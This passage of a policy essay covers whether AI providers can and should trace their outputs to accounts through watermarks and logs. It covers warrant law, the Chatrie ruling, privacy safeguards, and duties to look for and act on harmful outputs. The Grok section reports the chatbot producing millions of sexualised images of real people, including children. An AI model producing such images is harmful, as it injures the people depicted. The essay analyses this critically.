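Two bodies of American law could limit such demands. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what certain communication and computing services may disclose to the government, and protects the contents of messages more strongly than facts about an account. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* argues that the Act covers AI companies, that both prompts and responses are "contents", and that police therefore need a warrant for them.

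According to the legal scholars Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, whom Pfefferkorn cites, the history of the law shows that a communication does not require a second human, so a user's exchange with a chatbot can qualify. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated exchanges between browsers and websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and have accepted search queries as the contents of communications.

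The Maine warrant application supports her reading, because it cited the Act's rules on disclosure. She concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from an old template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. OpenAI requires a warrant for content but accepts a subpoena, which is usually easier to get, for other user information.

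A watermark with per-account keys could weaken this protection. To find the nurse through its log, a provider has to search the contents of many people's conversations. With per-account keys, it could test the printed letter and look up the matching account without opening anybody's chats. A prosecutor might then argue that a subpoena is enough because the name on the account is not content. The nurse could reply that the name reveals what she wrote in a private conversation.

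The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the other possible limit. The main recent case is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search for phones that had been within 150 metres around the time of the crime. Google first supplied anonymous location data for 19 devices. Police then got more data on nine of them and finally the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

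On 29 June, the Court ruled six to three that police had carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained his location data, even though they had asked for only two hours of data and Google held it. Under the older third-party doctrine, people lost Fourth Amendment protection for bank records and dialled phone numbers because they had voluntarily given them to a company. The majority declined to apply that doctrine here, and compared location records to the emails, photographs and calendars that people keep on a company's servers but reasonably regard as their own.

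The Court left a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the warrant's second and third steps unlawful because police, not a judge, chose whose data to examine. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) point out in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that because the Court did not rule on the warrant's validity, it also gave no rules for reverse searches of AI prompts.

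Whether prompts receive the same protection may depend on why people share them. Laperruque and Ringrose read the decision as depending on how sensitive the data is and whether the user wanted the company to have it for the company's own use. Prompts are easily sensitive enough. A prosecutor could argue that users also want the company to have their prompts, since they send them for the company's model to use. But people also send emails for a company's servers to process, and the majority counted emails among the things users regard as their own.

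The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' advice, *Chatrie v. United States*, argues that prompts are not materially different from search queries. Colorado's supreme court has found Google searches private, but Pennsylvania's has not. Even if prompts are protected, a warrant's breadth will matter. Before the *Chatrie* ruling, lawyers on a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie thought courts were more likely to accept a narrow demand for AI chats than one based on common search terms.

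The ruling may do little for people police have already traced. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will gain nothing from it, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective. A source identified through an overbroad prompt warrant would be even worse off, since no later ruling could make her anonymous again.

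### Printer dots

Colour laser printers offer an older example of a mark that can lead to a person. Many models print a grid of yellow dots, each a fraction of a millimetre wide, on every page. Their original purpose was to help governments catch counterfeiters. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers and found that they recorded the date, the time and the printer's serial number.

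To identify a person from the serial number in the dots, an investigator needs a second record, such as a sales receipt or an employer's log of print jobs. Similarly, identifying an account from its key requires the list that matches keys to accounts. But anyone who can read the dots can tell that two anonymous leaflets came from the same printer, even without knowing who owns it.

In 2017, a news site published a scan of a secret report that Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, had leaked. Outsiders found dots in the scan that showed when the report was printed. The FBI's account relied instead on an internal audit, which found that six people had printed the report, and on the fact that only Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer. The dots may not have been needed to identify her, just as OpenAI's records may not have been needed in the Maine case, because investigators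 in both cases had other ways to narrow down the suspects.

Printer dots and text watermarks differ in two ways that affect how dangerous they are. Printer dots are visible under magnification, so outsiders could discover them, and in 2018 German researchers released software that hides them under extra dots. A good text watermark is invisible. Retyping a printed page also removes the dots but leaves a text watermark intact, because the watermark is in the choice of words.

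### Who gains and who is exposed

The case for tracing outputs to accounts is strongest when the output does harm. Suppose a teacher finds a faked nude picture of herself circulating at her school. OpenAI's public checker might show that the company's tools made it, but she needs to know who asked for it. OpenAI (2026) says that civil requests for user data should identify the account, for example by email address, and that a name, IP address or phone number alone may not be enough. She has only the picture. If the company had marked it with an account number, she could use it to identify the account, although she would still need a court to order disclosure.

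Even then, the account holder might be innocent. A good image watermark survives editing, so if a pupil had taken somebody else's harmless AI portrait and altered it with another tool, the mark would lead to the person who made the portrait. The provider could guard against this by comparing the picture with a stored copy or fingerprint of the original, which again requires it to keep records.

Tracing is most likely to identify people who do not expect it. Someone who plans to make abusive fakes can download an open model with no mark or log. The nurse has no reason to think that using AI to correct her grammar could identify her. Some offenders are careless, as the Maine suspect was, so tracing would catch some of them. But a system that puts a personal mark on every output will collect far more information about people like the nurse than about offenders.

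The risk is also uneven among honest writers. *Watermarks Without Verification* lists the concern that detection falls most heavily on people writing in a second language, because they rely more on AI help. A dissident who has a chatbot translate an essay into English would be easier to trace than a fluent writer who doesn't need the help. If a government could compel the provider to name the account, it could identify the dissident without access to their computer or messages.

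The fear of being traced can do harm even if nobody is traced. In a post on chat logs, the EFF gives examples of prompts about obtaining abortion pills, staying safe at a protest and escaping an abusive relationship. It argues that people will hesitate to ask for such help if their conversations lack protection.

### Limiting what the provider can trace

The simplest safeguard is to give everyone the same key. In experiments by Aremu and colleagues, this reduced outsiders' success at identification to roughly chance. The mark can still show that a text came from the system, which is what the EU's marking rule requires, so only attribution to a person is lost.

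A compromise would be to give each key to a group of accounts. With a million accounts in groups of 1,000, a match would leave 1,000 possible authors. A hospital could still identify the author by finding the one who worked there.

Changing keys regularly makes it harder for outsiders to learn an account's habits. If the nurse's key changed every month and she published 100 texts a month under her own name, outsiders could collect at most 100 examples of any one key. The provider could still follow her across the changes unless it deleted its lists of old keys.

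Group keys and regular changes can also undermine each other. Suppose the provider shuffles the groups at random each month, and the nurse writes two anonymous letters in different months that plainly have the same author. Someone with the old lists would look for accounts that had been in both matching groups, and would find about one besides hers. A third letter from another month would almost certainly identify her. Keeping the groups fixed would avoid this, but would let outsiders learn each group's key.

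Access to the detector can be limited to certain outputs. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes detection keys that work only on outputs with a given label, such as a topic or course. A medical regulator could then test health advice but not political essays. The key would not limit the provider that issued it. Aremu and colleagues suspect that undetectable watermarks would also make it harder for outsiders to identify accounts, but they did not test this.

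Deleting logs quickly protects people from searches by both the provider and the police. Google's experience shows how much a change in storage can help. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, it moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, and then said it could no longer answer such warrants. An AI provider cannot do exactly the same, because its servers have to process each prompt, but it does not have to store the prompt afterwards.

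Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, the judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs, including API outputs it would normally have deleted after 30 days, as Willison described in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. That November, a judge ordered the company to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

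For text, a single shared key and a log that is deleted after 30 days seem a better default than a personal mark. Police who act quickly can ask the provider to preserve the relevant records while they seek a warrant, and the nurse's letter becomes untraceable through the provider after a month. But someone who discovers a serious abuse later may never learn who was responsible, and the provider loses the records it would need to warn customers about faulty code. Images may justify longer records, because a fake can do as much harm a year later as when it first appears.

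Existing rules cover only part of this. The EU's code limits the optional logs that help recognise outputs, and California's law stops public checkers from revealing personal provenance data. But Aremu and colleagues want limits on attribution itself, covering who may authorise it, how often, and how long anyone may keep the keys. They also want providers to disclose whether accounts have separate keys. An auditor could partly check this by opening several accounts, giving them the same prompts and testing whether a classifier can tell their outputs apart. Success would show that the keys are separate, but failure wouldn't rule that out, because the watermark might just be hard to learn.

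Publishing the number of government requests would help the public notice a change in how the police use these powers. The EFF wants providers to report bulk orders separately, fight them in court and warn users before handing over data. OpenAI already promises to notify users first unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. But the number of requests may not show how many people they affect. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and supplied data on 132 accounts. A single warrant for everyone who had received the login function would add one request and about 100 accounts to those totals.

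## Whether the ability to know should carry obligations

When a provider answers a warrant, it searches because a court has ordered it to. It can also search for its own reasons, such as to catch a rival that is distilling its model. It is less clear whether a provider should ever have to search for the benefit of other people, such as the hotel guests in the login case.

### Five possible duties

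An obligation of this kind could take several forms. A duty to build would require a provider to set up a way to recognise its outputs, such as a watermark. A duty to share would require it to let others use that method. A duty to look would require it to search for outputs that may be doing harm, and a duty to act would require it to respond to what it found, such as by warning a customer or taking down a picture. A duty to refrain would forbid some uses of its knowledge, such as copying a customer's unreleased product.

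The law can impose any of these duties without the others. The EU's marking rule requires providers to build a means of recognizing their outputs, but not to look for anything. Under American law, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. A regulator might want a provider to look without acting, for instance to estimate how many harmful images are circulating on sites the provider cannot control. A duty to refrain makes sense even for a provider that never looks for harm.

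The duties can also conflict. If a provider may read customers' logs only to run its service, it cannot search them for the flawed login check. Unless a provider also has a duty to build ways of tracing its outputs, it can easily escape a duty to look by leaving out the watermark and deleting its logs.

### What counts as knowing

Many laws that could make a provider act depend on what it knew, and they define knowledge in different ways.

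Actual knowledge means that somebody at the company knew. In the login case, the provider has actual knowledge of one flawed file once an employee has read the researcher's message and confirmed the flaw, but it doesn't have actual knowledge of the other copies until it searches its log. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act relies mainly on this standard to determine when a company is protected from liability for content it hosts.

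Constructive knowledge means what a company should have known, whether or not anybody there did. The Restatement's duty to warn after a sale extends to a seller who reasonably should know of the danger. If twelve customers complained about the login function in March and nobody compared their complaints, a court might treat the provider as having known of the problem by April.

The main American case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), about a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and it treated this as equivalent to knowledge. A provider would meet the test if its engineers suspected hundreds of flawed copies and its managers deleted the logs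 early so that nobody could count the copies. Routine deletion after 30 days would not meet it if the provider had chosen that period before anyone suspected a problem.

### The Digital Services Act as a model

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) ties a company's liability for illegal content to what it knows. Under Article 6, a host, meaning a service that stores information provided by its users, is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not actually know about it, or if it acts quickly to remove it once it does. In a claim for damages, the host can also lose this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a diligent business would have identified the illegality from such facts. This test is narrower than full constructive knowledge because it starts from facts the host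 already has and does not hold it responsible for everything a search would have found.

Article 8 forbids any general obligation on these companies to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A host may still learn of illegal content from a sufficiently precise notice or from its own investigation, but general awareness that people misuse the service does not count as such knowledge. A host can therefore lose its exemption from liability if it searches voluntarily, finds something illegal and leaves it up. Article 7 reduces this risk by providing that a host does not lose the exemption solely because it searched diligently and in good faith.

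The exemption probably does not cover a provider's own outputs. It applies to information that a user provides, and the Act's introductory notes exclude information that comes from the service itself. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* adds that the Court of Justice has refused the exemption to services whose active role gives them knowledge of the content or control over it. A user who types one sentence to get a picture has provided only the sentence, although a chatbot company could argue that the user determined the picture by writing the prompt. Without the exemption, the company would be liable only if some other law made it so.

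Article 8 would probably not prevent lawmakers from requiring a provider to look for its own outputs either, because it protects companies as intermediaries for other people's information. This is less certain for stored chats, which a provider arguably hosts for its users.

The Act is therefore a useful analogy only up to a point. A host's ignorance is easy to excuse because strangers supply its content, and there is too much for it to read. A provider also struggles to find copies of its outputs across the web, but it made those outputs, so it has a weaker claim to be free of obligations. The privacy reason for limiting monitoring applies to both.

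Van de Kerkhof, in *To Host or Not to Host*, argues that even hosts should have a narrower exemption from liability, because they now play a central part in public debate and run sophisticated moderation systems. This reasoning bases a company's duties on what it can do as well as what it knows, as does the case for a duty on AI providers.

The EU's current rules on marking and hosting leave a gap, because neither set requires the company that makes an image to find out where it went. The marking rule applies to that company, while the platform rules apply to the company that spreads the image. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that draft guidelines on the AI Act generally do not treat a platform that only hosts other people's AI content as a deployer, while the Digital Services Act puts separate duties on very large platforms and search engines.

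### The argument for looking and acting

The main argument for an obligation has three premises: the provider made the output, only the provider can easily recognise it, and other people face harm from it that they cannot see. The conclusion is that the provider should look for such outputs and act on what it finds.

**The provider made the output.** xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X, disputed a version of this premise when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated sexualised images made with Grok. Its report on their compliance with Canada's privacy law for businesses, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), quotes their position that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Office rejected this position, finding the companies accountable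 for what Grok produced because they had built it, hosted it and offered it commercially. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the finding as a warning that AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse.

Both sides can be partly right, because a user and a provider can share responsibility for one output. Asking who chose the harmful part helps to divide that responsibility. Nobody asked for a login page that accepts an empty code, so the flaw came from the model. A user who asks for a naked picture of a classmate has chosen the harm, but the provider could have made its system refuse. If a nurse writes a letter and the model only corrects the commas, the letter is still hers. The premise is true of the login flaw, partly true of the picture, and mostly false of the letter.

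Many providers' terms give customers whatever rights exist in their outputs. These terms weaken any claim that a provider may track an output as its own property, but they don't remove the provider's responsibility for a defect.

Only the provider can easily recognise long watermarked text as its own output, if it keeps the key. Anyone can recognise images that can be checked with a public tool, and the login function is too short and ordinary for even the provider to recognise with confidence. Recognising a picture also doesn't reveal whether the woman in it agreed to it.

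**Other people face harm they cannot see.** A duty to look is most useful to them, because they don't know they have anything to complain about. The hotel guest is one example, since nothing on the login page shows that it is unsafe. Someone whose fake nude is circulating at her school may already know about it. If she does, she can complain, and a duty to answer her might be enough.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth, that searching would do more good than harm. This depends on how often searches find something, what the provider can do about it, and whose private material the provider reads. A standing duty to search all outputs for anything harmful would be far more intrusive than the narrow log search in the login case, and most of what it flagged could be innocent. The argument therefore supports a duty to search for a specified, serious harm once there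 is some reason for suspicion, but gives much weaker support for searching all outputs.

### Rewarding ignorance

If a provider only has to act on what it knows, it can save money by not finding out. Suppose 1,000 harmful copies of its outputs are online. A search would cost $50,000 and find 800. The provider could get 700 of those removed in time, but would face claims of $10,000 for each of the other 100 it found.

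| Rule | Cost if it searches | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for copies it actually knows about | $1,050,000 | $0 |
| The same, but excused if it searched and acted in good faith | $50,000 | $0 |
| Liable for copies a reasonable search would have found | $1,050,000 | $8,000,000 |
| The same, but excused if it searched and acted in good faith | $50,000 | $8,000,000 |

A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company if it behaves in a certain way, removes most of the penalty for searching. Doing nothing is still cheaper, so the provider's reason to search has to come from something else, such as a constructive-knowledge standard, a direct duty or pressure from customers.

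Wilful blindness covers only the worst cases, in which a company suspected a problem and deliberately avoided confirming it, and this is hard to prove. The law can also require companies to assess risks regardless of what they know. The Digital Services Act does this for very large platforms, which must identify and reduce the risks their services create. This requirement is compatible with the ban on general monitoring, because a company can study how people misuse a feature without inspecting every post.

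Even that duty can fail. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, although people could use it inside the network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The omission of Grok shows that a company can limit what it has to know by choosing which services to assess, though it does not prove that X was avoiding knowledge. Vergnolle wants the European Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments at will.

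### More logging, smaller companies and the value of secrets

A duty to check where outputs end up could push providers to keep more records, which would make everyone easier to trace. With a six-month log, the provider could identify all 600 accounts that received the login function instead of about 100, but it would have to keep every customer's prompts for five months longer.

A provider can have a duty to search the data it already holds without a duty to hold more. Similarly, under Article 10 of the Digital Services Act, an order for information about a user can cover only data that the company has already collected to provide its service. Some searches need no account records, such as testing public pages for a watermark or comparing uploads with the fingerprint of an abusive picture. A duty limited in this way would miss many old copies, and a public warning would have to cover those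 copies.

**Small and open-weight providers.** A search programme costing $200,000 a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earned $2 billion, but 20% for one that earned $1 million. Someone who publishes a model's weights may be unable to meet a duty to search because they have neither a log nor a key. Lawmakers could apply the duty only above a certain number of users, as California does with its detection tool requirement, and place it on whoever runs the model. A small provider could still answer requests about specific items, since that cost rises with the number of requests.

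If some systems are exempt, people who plan to do harm can move to them. But size alone doesn't determine what a company can do. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A company of that size could have hired more safety staff.

**Information as property.** The legal scholar Anthony Kronman offered an economic defence of secrecy in a 1978 article, *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*. He distinguished information that people pay to find from information they come across by chance. In his view, a mining company that finds ore through an aerial survey may buy the land without telling the owner what it found. If it had to tell, the owner would raise the price, and companies would have little reason to pay for surveys. People need no such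 reward for information they come across by chance, because they would have had it anyway.

Kronman gives a good argument against making providers publish everything they learn. If a provider pays for a crawl and a detector to estimate its market share among law firms, it might not bother if it had to give the result to its rivals. The argument is weaker for the login flaw, because the researcher reported the flaw for free and the provider's log is a by-product of running the service. Kronman was also writing about two parties to a bargain, and the hotel guest is not bargaining with anyone.

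Paid safety testing is harder to classify. A provider spends money to find flaws in its model, and a duty to disclose each one might lead it to test less. But it would still have a reason to test, because customers leave if its code keeps failing. Requiring it to warn about serious flaws while letting it keep its methods and commercial findings secret would preserve most of the incentive Kronman cared about. Knowledge gained from watermarks needs even less protection, because EU law now requires providers to build them whether or not they profit from that knowledge.

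### The Grok images

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button that let users alter pictures on X, including other people's. Users soon began asking Grok to undress real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

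The companies told the Canadian regulator that they learned of the problem on 28 December and began "sweeps" to find and remove the images. They did not add technical measures to stop the @Grok account from making more until 8 January. In March, X said that violations had fallen by about half, but did not say from what total. By then it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada.

Images continued to circulate and new ones appeared. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website in June. In September, Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) described the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's finding that people had been able to make child abuse images with Grok. The *New York Times* had also found abuse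 material on X that the authorities had already flagged.

The case for a duty to look is strong here, at least for images on the companies' own servers. Neither company needs a watermark or a crawl of the web to find those, and journalists found some from outside the companies. Material that the authorities have already flagged is even easier to find, because a company can compare files with lists of known hashes.

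xAI told the regulator that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images its standalone app had made. It could have estimated the number by sampling. If 2% of a random 10,000 images were harmful, the estimate would normally be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Reviewers would have to see some private images, so the company would need to limit who took part and what they could keep. A duty to build should include this ability to measure harm, since a company that cannot count its harmful outputs cannot show that its safeguards work.

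A duty to look for copies elsewhere could be limited to images that somebody has identified. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed courts to order a host to remove content identical or equivalent to something already found illegal, despite the ban on general monitoring. X could store a fingerprint of each identified picture and block matching uploads. xAI says it has begun to check social media sites for content that breaks its rules, though it can only delete content it hosts itself and must ask other companies to remove content from their sites.

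The duty to act is clearest for sexual images of children, because no consent could make them acceptable. With pictures of adults, a provider cannot tell from the image whether the person consented. The Canadian regulator concluded that companies should not allow sexualised deepfakes of people whose consent they have not verified. This suggests removing existing sexualised pictures of identifiable people unless somebody can prove consent, rather than waiting for each victim to find out and complain.

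Under the Digital Services Act, responsibility depends on how a picture reached X. xAI runs the @Grok account, which posted many of the images in public threads, so xAI appears to have supplied those itself. X could say it only hosted another company's posts, but the hosting exemption in Article 6 does not apply if the account acted under X's authority or control. X provides the chatbot built into its network, so it would struggle to claim that it only hosts that chatbot's images. If a user made a picture in the standalone app and uploaded it to X, X would have the exemption until it learned of the picture.

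Knowledge matters in the American disputes too. In September, an abuse survivor sued, alleging that Grok had used photos of her to make new illegal images. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, reported that Elon Musk, who controls the companies, had denied being aware of any naked underage images from Grok. Musk's own lack of awareness would not show that his companies were unaware. On 28 December, the @Grok account had posted an apology for a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing. After that, the companies knew of at least one such image and had good reason to suspect more, so a decision to stop looking would have come close to wilful blindness. They did look, and the dispute is over whether they did enough.

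Plaintiffs are also trying to avoid the issue of knowledge. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes claims that the chatbot itself, and not only its users, is directly responsible for the images. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies over Grok's design (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states also allege the companies failed to stop the images spreading on X. A provider that built an unsafe product cannot defend itself against the design claim by saying it did not know where each picture went.

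Techdirt reported in July that xAI had sued a user over abuse images made with Grok while facing lawsuits over such images itself, and that police had made some arrests based on X's reports. The companies can therefore sometimes link an image to an account. Even then, the law can hold both the user and the company responsible.

### The Florida report

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), which is based largely on the arrest report, Anthropic's system flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her, and on 30 September prosecutors charged her with a felony. The case became widely known in October. She said she uses AI like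 a "diary". Anthropic had not commented publicly.

This case concerns a conversation, not a released output. The user, not Anthropic, wrote the alarming words, so the argument from having made the output gives no reason for a duty here. Anthropic also did not have to recognise or locate anything in the outside world, and a watermark would not have helped.

Anthropic, however, had more exclusive access to the information than in any of the earlier cases. Other people can see a printed letter or a public picture, but nobody else could have read this chat. That makes a warning more valuable, but it also makes the search more intrusive. Testing a published page for a watermark reveals little that its author has not made public, while scanning chats can expose thoughts that people have told no one else. A provider's duty to look for its released outputs would not imply a duty to read private conversations.

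A duty to act could still arise after a reviewer had read the threat. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company does not have a therapist's relationship with its users, but the danger to the victim is the same. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Under Article 8, the host has no general duty to look for such information.

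Anthropic's privacy policy allows, but does not require, such disclosures when the company believes in good faith that they are reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. A company with that discretion might report too much or too little. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a safety team then reviewed chats naming people he was targeting. She says the company failed to warn any of them.

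People understandably want more monitoring after a case like hers. Suppose a provider scans 10 million conversations a day, ten of which contain real plans for violence. A system that catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest will also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. To find the nine threats, reviewers would also have to read those 1,000 conversations, which might be fiction, dark jokes or diary entries. If reviewers reported only clear and imminent danger to an identifiable target, most of the people wrongly flagged would never hear from the police, but someone would still have read their chats.

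The Florida case therefore supports a narrow duty to act on a credible threat that a provider has already found. Whether providers should scan private chats for threats is a separate question about confidentiality, and evidence that they can find their outputs on the web doesn't help answer it.

### Proposals

The table compares five ways of putting these duties into practice. "Option" marks a measure that no source discussed here proposes for AI providers in this form.

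| Proposal | Duty it serves | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering queries from a victim or maintainer | Sharing and acting | Option | Helps only people who already suspect something |
| A neutral body that holds watermark keys | Sharing | Option | One theft could expose every provider's key |
| Regular outside audits | Looking and refraining | The Canadian regulator, for Grok's safeguards; extending them to internal uses of knowledge is an option | Auditors see only what the company records or shows them |
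| Safe harbour for good-faith searching | Looking | EU law, for hosts; extending it to a provider's own outputs is an option | Gives no reason to search |
| Limits on purpose | Refraining | Aremu and colleagues, for watermark attribution | Hard to check from outside |

A proposed query right would let the person in a fake picture, or the maintainer of a faulty program, send the item to the provider. The provider would have to say whether it recognised the item and whether it knew of a fault. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 is a partial model. It requires platforms to remove an intimate image, including an AI fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act applies to platforms that host the image, while a query right would also apply to the company whose model made it.

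The provider should not name an account in its answer. Otherwise a hospital manager could claim that the nurse's letter had harmed the hospital and use the query to find her. Maintainers might have to prove that they control the program, to keep attackers from using the service to find vulnerable code.

An independent body could test disputed items with keys from many providers. In the login case, the booking site would not have to rely on the provider's test result. The body would need only the keys that identify each provider's system, and should not receive lists that link keys to accounts. To reduce the risk of theft, the provider could split its key into three parts, keep one, and give the others to the body and an auditor. Any two parts would be enough to rebuild the key, so the provider could not block a test and a thief would have to steal two parts.

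The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended a yearly audit of Grok's safeguards by an independent third party, including statistics on how well they work. It also asked for proof of regular monitoring that protects privacy. The companies agreed to both but refused to suspend Grok's image generator in the meantime. An auditor could test their monitoring by placing harmless marked images on public pages and counting how many it found.

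An audit of internal use would check who had searched customer logs, for what purpose, and whether a product team had received the results. The start-up that makes software for vets might find such an audit more useful than any promise in a contract, because it cannot inspect the provider's records itself.

Lawmakers could extend the safe harbour principle of Article 7 to providers that look for their own outputs. The protection should cover the search and any honest mistakes, but not a decision to ignore what the search found. It should also depend on how the provider searched, since reading every customer's prompts to find one faulty function would go much further than necessary.

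To the objection that attribution is the whole point of watermarking, Aremu and colleagues reply that they accept single, authorised uses for a stated purpose. They worry that the same access lets somebody follow a person from one context to another. They want rules on whether results from separate investigations may be combined, and a way for the people affected to contest such practices. A provider could record a purpose for each search, so that the list of customers who received the flawed login check would go to the staff who write the warnings and not to the sales team.

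All five proposals need somebody who can enforce them. In a news release about the Grok case, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for powers to fine companies and order them to comply. Regulators in Europe already have such powers over very large platforms, but the European Commission's investigation of X was still open on 3 December, almost a year after the images first spread.
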